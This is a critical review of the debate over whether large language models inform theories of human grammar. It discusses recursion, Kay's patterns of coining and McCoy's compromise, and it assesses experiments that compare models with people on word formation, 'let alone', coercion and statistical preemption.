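In the commentary *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) reject using language models to study human language. They argue that human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures recursively, by applying an operation to its own output. A language model calculates probabilities for strings of words, much as Andrey Markov did for the vowels and consonants of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. It also needs vastly more words than a child hears.

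Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can be both probabilistic and recursive. Probabilistic context-free grammars, which linguists have used for decades, attach a probability to each phrase structure rule. Here is a fragment with invented numbers:

NP → Det N (probability 0.7)

NP → NP PP (probability 0.3)

The lower rule makes a noun phrase out of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase (PP), so it can apply repeatedly to produce "the key", "the key to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinet in the hall". The grammar gives every such phrase a probability and a hierarchical structure. Training on strings is no obstacle in principle either, since children also receive a stream of sound without brackets. The argument from probability therefore fails, but this leaves open whether any particular model has learned a recursive system. The contrast in the amount of data is a separate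 point that still stands.

Bolhuis and colleagues add that people, unlike models, distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, who taught people real rules of a foreign language alongside invented rules that depended on the linear position of words. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the invented rules than to the real ones, while Futrell and Mahowald stress that people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as real Italian. If so, merely being able to learn an unnatural pattern doesn't distinguish models from people.

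Weissweiler and colleagues deal with recursion briefly and not very well. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot handle context-free grammars in general, but linguists usually think human syntax needs at least that much power. In the preprint, Weissweiler and colleagues answer that this limitation doesn't matter because languages depend on context instead of following strict rules. This confuses two senses of "context". In the mathematical classification of grammars, context-sensitive grammars are more powerful than context-free ones, so a language that required one would be even harder for a transformer. A better answer is that people have limits too. Most readers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", and a model of human language need not do better.

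The complaint about recursion becomes more concrete in Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, which appeared in December 2025. They tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early that year. One item begins from "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow: dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The researchers replaced "dog" with the nonce word "glart", which they defined as a group of alien creatures and also as the action of pleasing. They then added one word too many:

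Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts

The model classified this string and an even longer one as grammatical. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the model had failed to generalize basic phrase structure rules.

Futrell and Mahowald object that even professional linguists would be unsure how to answer, since the definition doesn't say whether the verb takes an object or whether the one who pleases is the subject. They report that newer models gave excellent answers. But they quote a string of five words, not six, so they did not repeat the published test. Their complaint does apply to the published version. If "glart" could take two objects, as "teach" does, all six words would fit, as in "Children parents teach teach friends games". A verb of pleasing probably wouldn't take two objects, so Murphy and colleagues have the more natural answer. Still, a speaker has to know which patterns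 a verb can enter before judging the string, and constructionists emphasize this kind of item-specific knowledge. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no scores from people, so nobody knows how many English speakers would notice the extra word.

### Kay's patterns of coining

Another objection comes from Paul Kay, a founder of construction grammar, who thinks a grammar should contain only what speakers need in order to produce and understand the sentences of their language. Anyone who knows "red", "ball" and the pattern for combining adjectives with nouns can produce and understand "red ball". "Easy as pie" and "dead as a doornail" also follow a pattern, roughly an adjective plus "as" plus a noun phrase, that means "very" plus the adjective. But a learner who knows the pattern and the words still can't tell that people say "easy as pie" and not "easy as cake". Speakers have to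 learn each phrase separately, and then they don't need the pattern to produce or understand it. Kay calls this kind of pattern a pattern of coining. Speakers sometimes use one as a model for a new phrase, much as they invent new words, but he does not count it as part of the grammar.

If Kay is right, Weissweiler and colleagues have made grammar look less rule-like by including patterns of coining in it. Without those patterns, the remaining constructions are productive, which brings them closer to rules. "X is the new Y" would probably remain, since people easily understand new instances of it.

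Goldberg's approach has no such boundary, which is sensible because many patterns are partly productive. Speakers extend the double-object construction to "tweet" but not to "explain", so it is neither as free as "red ball" nor as fixed as "easy as pie". Kay's distinction matters less for testing language models, because a model that talks like a person has to handle both kinds of pattern. But it would affect how errors are diagnosed. If a model produced "easy as cake", Kay would attribute the error to a gap in its stock of phrases, not to its grammar.

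### Formal structure inside a network

In the commentary *Not-so-strange love*, Thomas McCoy (2026) thinks that the two traditions are more compatible than either side supposes. McCoy agrees that language models lend some support to usage-based theories, which hold that grammar emerges from the statistics of how people talk, but adds that a network can also embody a formal theory. McCoy's example uses Optimality Theory, a generative framework that describes a language as a ranking of constraints, such as a preference for syllables that begin with a consonant. When two constraints conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence.

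McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages drawn from a theory of this kind, so that it learned what sort of language to expect. It could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000, and it could handle words longer than any it had seen. The network could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but it needed far more data to do so, which means the theory's absolute prohibition had become a strong bias. McCoy suggests that such a system can be discrete at an abstract level of description and graded in its mechanism.

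Futrell and Mahowald accept that existing models may have learned formal structures, and say it would be a "striking victory for generativism" if a learner with few built-in biases turned out to have done so. They call language models compatible with generative linguistics but still count the models' success in favour of usage-based accounts. Their reason is that a neural network researcher from the 1980s could feel vindicated by today's models, while a generative linguist of the same period could not, because the models did not grow out of generative theory.

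This is a fair way to judge predictions, since prominent generative linguists did expect statistical learners to fail. We can infer much less from it about what the successful learners have acquired, which could include rules, and little about children, who learn from far less language. Two other commentators, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski, criticize the whole compromise and call its centrism an illusion.

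Futrell and Mahowald's later compromise is milder than the 2025 paper. In the preprint, Weissweiler and colleagues wrote that rules are necessary for natural language only "in limited cases, if at all", whereas Futrell and Mahowald credit linguistic theory with the best available account of human linguistic competence. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that counts as real because it predicts behaviour well, even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. Dennett's standard example is a person's beliefs. By this standard, a rule of subject–verb agreement can be real although no neuron or circuit contains it. Mahowald can consistently hold both positions only if "not based on rules" is a claim about how speakers store and use their knowledge, not about every useful description of a language.

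### What would count as a failure

In the preprint's abstract, Weissweiler and colleagues suggested that models' failures to obey rules "may be a feature rather than a bug". But if passing a rule-based test shows that a model can generalize, and failing it shows that the model is humanlike, no result could count against the model.

The solution is to count every departure from measured human behaviour as a failure, and nothing else. A model that accepted "She explained him the story" as readily as "She told him the story" would fail, because it would be following a rule that people don't follow. Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment in which people got the verb right 85% of the time in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that also scored 85% would still fail unless it tended to go wrong on the same sentences as people.

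Defenders of rules can reconcile a two-valued grammar with almost any data if they can adjust plausibility and memory in the equation for acceptability after seeing the ratings. They need to measure those influences independently, just as constructionists need to show that people share a model's supposed errors.

Both sides therefore need evidence of how speakers judge the test sentences, and they often lack it. Murphy and colleagues marked o3-mini-high wrong for rejecting "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", arguing that Saul might be a pet or a robot offered as a prize. Until someone asks English speakers how many of them would think of that, the model's answer can't count as evidence for or against the model.

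## What experiments on language models show

Some recent experiments make the comparison between models and people that both sides need, and others test models against an explicit theory of how people generalize. Weissweiler or Mahowald co-wrote five of the studies described here, though not every result favours their position.

### Rules or analogy

English speakers turn adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". The adjective's own ending often determines which, so "available" gives "availability" and "selfish" gives "selfishness". But some adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" take "-ity" and others take "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness". Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used this variation to test how a language model generalizes. Where a pattern is perfectly regular,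 a rule and an analogy with known words predict the same noun, so only the variable endings can distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers made up 50 adjectives for each of four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". Neither these adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The researchers checked which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability and compared its choices with those of two cognitive models fitted to the same text. The Minimal Generalization Learner infers rules and applies the most reliable one that matches the new word. The Generalized Context Model stores examples and picks the noun ending whose examples are, in total, most similar to the new word. Each cognitive model had two versions, one counting every distinct word once and the other counting every occurrence.

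Both kinds of model matched GPT-J equally well on "-able" (89%) and "-ish" (nearly 100%). The table shows their agreement on the other two endings with GPT-J and with the majority choice of 22 English speakers. The human figures come from the study's preprint (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024).

| Compared with | Ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
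|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-J | -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| People | -ive | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| People | -ous | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% |

For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule learner predicts "pepulativity", because "-ity" is the usual ending after "-tive". GPT-J and the analogical model that counts occurrences both predict "pepulativeness", because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26.

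Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J can't be forming all these nouns by rule, but their results are less decisive. For "-ive", the best analogical model beats the best rule model by under three points, a difference that is not statistically significant. The analogical model that counts distinct words does worse than the rules. Random guessing would agree with GPT-J half the time, so even the best model leaves much unexplained.

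The preprint adds a test with real words. If speakers build "selfishness" by rule whenever they need it, they have no reason to store it, and it shouldn't matter how often they have met it. The researchers took adjectives for which the training text contained only one of the two possible nouns, and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

confidence = log P(attested noun) − log P(unattested noun)

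GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in its training data than about nouns that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all ten adjective endings tested, including "-ish" and "-less", which almost always take "-ness". The result refutes the idea that the model forms these nouns by a rule and keeps no memory of them. The model could still use a rule alongside memory, because learning to predict text raises the probability of any frequent word, however the model forms new ones.

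The analogical model that counts each distinct word once came closest to the human choices but was the worst match for GPT-J. GPT-J agreed with the human majority on 63% of the "-ive" words and 50% of the "-ous" words. GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, agreed on only 44% and 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Hofmann and colleagues explain that people disregard how often they have heard each known word when they judge a new one, and that the language models seem unable to do this. So people may well generalize by similarity, as constructionists expect, but using a more abstract record of known words than the models do.

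Retraining could settle how the models choose between "-ness" and "-ity". Researchers could remove most occurrences of "manipulativeness" from the training text and retrain GPT-J. If the model then switched from "pepulativeness" to "pepulativity" but treated less similar "-ive" words as before, a general rule could hardly explain the change.

### Learning a rare construction from its relatives

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and an adjective normally comes after the number. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed every phrase of this kind from a training text and trained new models on what remained. The models still showed knowledge of the pattern. They probably learned it partly from sentences like "Six months is all I need", which also treat a plural stretch of time as a single unit.

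This supports the idea that constructions form a connected network, in which a learner can work out a rare pattern from more common ones. Similarly, Qing Yao, Misra, Weissweiler and Mahowald (2025) found that models' preferences between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her" depended on indirect evidence as well as on direct examples of the two patterns.

A defender of rules can accept both findings. If a rule lets any measure phrase count as singular, "a" can combine with "five days" just as it does with "week". A model that learned the rule from "six months is" would not need to see the rarer phrase. Researchers could test the two explanations by removing the related phrases from the training data in stages, starting with the most similar. On the constructionist account, the model's knowledge should fade gradually and unevenly, lasting longest for the phrases that most resemble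 what is left. A strict rule should cover all measure phrases equally as long as the model has enough evidence to learn it.

In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) point out that most studies that edit the training text examine what helps a model extend a pattern, and few examine what stops it from doing so. A learner that extends patterns too readily would do well in the first kind of study.

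### What constructions mean

A model can learn which words go together without learning what the combination means. Shijia Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) reported this failure with the pattern "so … that". In "The box was so heavy that the shelf broke", the weight causes the break, while in "I'm so glad that you came", the visit causes the gladness. According to their title, even large models get such constructions "right for the wrong reasons".

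Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), including Weissweiler and Misra, got a more positive result in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*. They tested language models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift than the tiny one. They built about 3,500 pairs of test sentences for each expression, using adjectives of size, brightness, beauty and quality.

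After the sentence about the rocks, a model saw two possible continuations, one saying that lifting the tiny rock is easier than lifting the huge one and the other saying that it is harder. A model might prefer "easier" just because it knows about rocks, so the researchers repeated the test with "or" in place of "let alone". With S for surprisal, they calculated:

Δ(let alone) = S(harder | let alone) − S(easier | let alone)

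Δ(or) = S(harder | or) − S(easier | or)

A model passed an item if Δ(let alone) was greater than Δ(or), meaning that "let alone" itself had pushed the model towards the right continuation. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

Of the 36 models, those with fewer than about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) mostly scored at or below chance on meaning. Pythia-12b, with 12 billion, scored 96.5%, but scores did not depend only on size. One model with only 400 million parameters reached 93.3%, while OLMo2-13b scored only 63.9%. The tests of form were much easier, and nearly every model scored above 80% on points of grammar such as whether "let alone" needs a negative before it. Pythia-12b also learned the form much earlier in its training than the meaning.

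Scivetti and colleagues then reversed the scale, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12b usually shifted towards this conclusion, though less reliably than towards the sensible one. This is good evidence that it had learned something about "let alone" itself and wasn't relying only on facts about rocks. Two smaller models relied more on plausibility.

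The measure is generous, because a model can pass without preferring the right continuation, as long as it favours that continuation more than it did with "or". The paper also concludes that models fail if they learn from no more text than a person does, but the smallest training text among the listed models has about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a child hears. The models trained on it were also small, so it is hard to tell whether their size or the amount of text limited their performance.

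The test also falls short by the standards of Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, because its sentences come from templates and its correct answers come from linguists' analysis of "let alone" rather than from people's judgments. A stronger test would use natural examples and ask people and models how far each conclusion follows. It would also include things with no familiar ranking, so that a listener could learn which is more extreme only from the construction. An earlier test by Scivetti's group came close to this with "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", and a small model failed it.

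Coercion, in which a word takes on a meaning that fits its construction, gives some further evidence. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) introduced invented nouns in four sentences of context. A "glempkit", for example, was something that Jim could rinse, cork and lift by the rim. They then asked whether "he sipped the glempkit", where the container stands for its contents, sounded more natural than a sentence in which a substance stood for its container. Two human annotators chose the first kind 94% of the time, Qwen3-32B 85% and GPT-5.4 75%, while some smaller models were close to chance. The larger models evidently inferred what sort of thing a glempkit was. But they only had to choose the more natural sentence, which a model could do without being able to identify what Jim drank.

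### Knowing what not to say

Speakers also know which wordings to avoid. Most people would say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat", although "the cat is asleep" is fine. Boyd and Goldberg explained such gaps by statistical preemption, in which regularly encountering one wording teaches people to avoid a competing one. In their experiments, people extended this restriction to invented adjectives of the same kind, even ones they had never seen in a sentence.

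Bonial and colleagues adapted these experiments for language models. They had the models choose between sentences like "The asleep cat purred" and "The cat that was asleep purred", and paired each adjective with a control of similar meaning, such as "sleeping" for "asleep". In a second version, they replaced the real words with invented ones, such as "asneld" for "asleep" and "blelming" for "sleeping". The table shows how often the adjective came before the noun.

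| | "Asleep" type, real | Control, real | "Asleep" type, invented | Control, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Boyd and Goldberg) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

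With real words, every model in the table avoids putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun. With invented words, people still show a difference of 26 points. No model shows more than 7.5 points in the same direction, which is three sentences out of 40 test items, and GPT-5.4 shows a difference in the opposite direction.

The comparison with people is imperfect because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own sentences, while the models chose between two, so Bonial and colleagues compare the gaps and not the individual percentages. Researchers could easily give people the same choice. If their gap disappeared too, the models' failure would be a product of the task.

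Models might also have failed because they didn't recognize "asneld" as the same kind of word as "asleep". When Bonial and colleagues asked three of the models to classify the invented adjectives as restricted or ordinary, the models were right at least 90% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the models have learned the category but don't use it. But all the restricted words began with "a" and none of the controls did, so the models could have sorted them by first letter without having learned the category.

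The same team found a milder problem with invented verbs. People say "push the box to me" but not "push me the box", whereas "sell" allows both patterns. GPT-5.4 chose the "push me the box" pattern for 15% of real verbs like "push" and 37.5% of real verbs like "sell". With invented verbs, whose meanings it had to gather from context, the figures were 20% and 32.5%. The restriction partly carried over, perhaps because it follows from what the verbs mean. The restriction on "asleep", by contrast, is a historical accident, because such adjectives began as prepositional phrases.

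To find out how models acquire restrictions in the first place, Wang and colleagues controlled what they learned from. English speakers say "She made him laugh", not "She laughed him". If preemption is at work, hearing the first sentence should count against the second. The researchers trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sleep", they removed every causative use like "made him laugh" from one copy of the text. From another copy they removed the same number of other uses of the verb, so that only the kind of evidence differed. They then measured the average surprisal per word of sentences like "Tommy laughed me". Preemption predicts:

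S(laughed me | causatives kept) > S(laughed me | causatives removed)

The results were mostly the opposite. Models trained on text without "made him laugh" gave "laughed me" an even lower probability. They seem to have treated the acceptable sentence as evidence that the unacceptable one was possible too. This makes sense if they had learned from verbs like "boil", which allow both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". Learning from related patterns also helped the models with "a beautiful five days", but here it led to a mistake.

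When the researchers removed the causatives of all verbs, 7,452 in total, they did find a weak effect in the predicted direction. The models may therefore learn restrictions from the language as a whole but not verb by verb, although most theories of preemption place the effect at the level of individual verbs.

The experiment has limits. The full text contained only 15 causative uses of "smile" and 99 of "laugh", so removing them made little difference to what a model read. The effects for "smile" and "sneeze" switched to the predicted direction with a different way of splitting text into tokens. The researchers also counted phrases with "let", but "let her sleep" is a weak competitor to "slept her" because it describes permission more than causation. People do seem to learn by preemption in controlled conditions, however. Anna Samara and colleagues (2025) found evidence of it in adults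 and children learning artificial languages.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about models in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* They measured preemption as a difference in surprisal:

ΔS = S("donated the library the books") − S("donated the books to the library")

Across 80 verbs, this difference correlated closely with human preferences (r = 0.79 for LLaMA-2 7B). When they trained GPT-2 further on three times as many examples of the usual wording, ΔS rose by 0.73 bits. Wang and colleagues object that extra training on the usual wording lowers the surprisal of that wording, which increases ΔS even if the unusual wording becomes no less likely. When they applied a similar difference to their own models, preemption appeared to affect "go", "laugh" and "sneeze", but the effect vanished when they looked only at the bad sentences. Their objection is convincing for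 the training experiment, but it doesn't undermine the correlation with human preferences, which fits the finding that models respect restrictions on words they know.

These failures matter because they are measured against what people did in the "asneld" test, which is a matter of degree, and not against a strict rule that people ignore. A model that puts "asneld" before a noun as readily as "blelming" falls short by the standard that Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg recommend, so their position can be tested. The failures are also awkward for their argument, because the models avoid putting familiar adjectives of this kind before a noun but don't extend the restriction to new ones, and extending it is the more rule-like part of what people do. Boyd and Goldberg themselves inferred that speakers have an abstract category of such adjectives.

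Further experiments could test preemption more directly. Boyd and Goldberg found that people avoided using an invented adjective before a noun more after seeing it once or twice in phrases like "The cat that was asneld". A model that did the same after one or two such examples, but not after as many uninformative ones, would be learning from the competing form much as people do.

### Constructions that nobody was looking for

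All these experiments begin with a construction that linguists already recognize. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, asked whether models also draw distinctions that people don't. They collected 100 sentences for each of five basic patterns, such as the passive and the double-object construction. They then gave GPT-4 six sentences with the same pattern and asked which three belonged to a construction with a made-up name, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". GPT-4 nearly always picked three, and by their measure it grouped the same sentences together more than 90% of the time, regardless of the invented name or the example in the prompt.

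In a second experiment, they used an algorithm to divide Pythia-1.4b's internal representations of each set of 100 sentences into two clusters. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the clusters apart. It scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, higher than the 0.79 to 0.93 the same method scored on the real differences between the five patterns. The one exception was the passive, where one version of the representations formed a single cluster. The sentences in the two clusters looked to the researchers like the same construction, but a linguist who had proposed such a division beforehand would have taken the classifier's score as confirmation.

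This is a serious warning about the method, but weaker evidence that the models have learned extra constructions. The algorithm chose each division because the representations differed there, so a classifier using the same representations was almost certain to find it. The prompt required GPT-4 to return three sentences, which encouraged it to find a difference. Any two sentences would also rarely appear together in more than one prompt, and the paper doesn't report how consistent random choices would have been by the same measure.

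Dunn and Eida also don't show that people lack these distinctions, because they use linguists' introspection as the human standard. Goldberg holds that speakers know many constructions tied to particular words, and some of the models' groupings could reflect such knowledge. Asking ordinary speakers to sort the same sentences would help test this. Meanwhile, researchers who claim to have found a construction inside a model need to show that their method doesn't find an arbitrary division of the same sentences just as easily.
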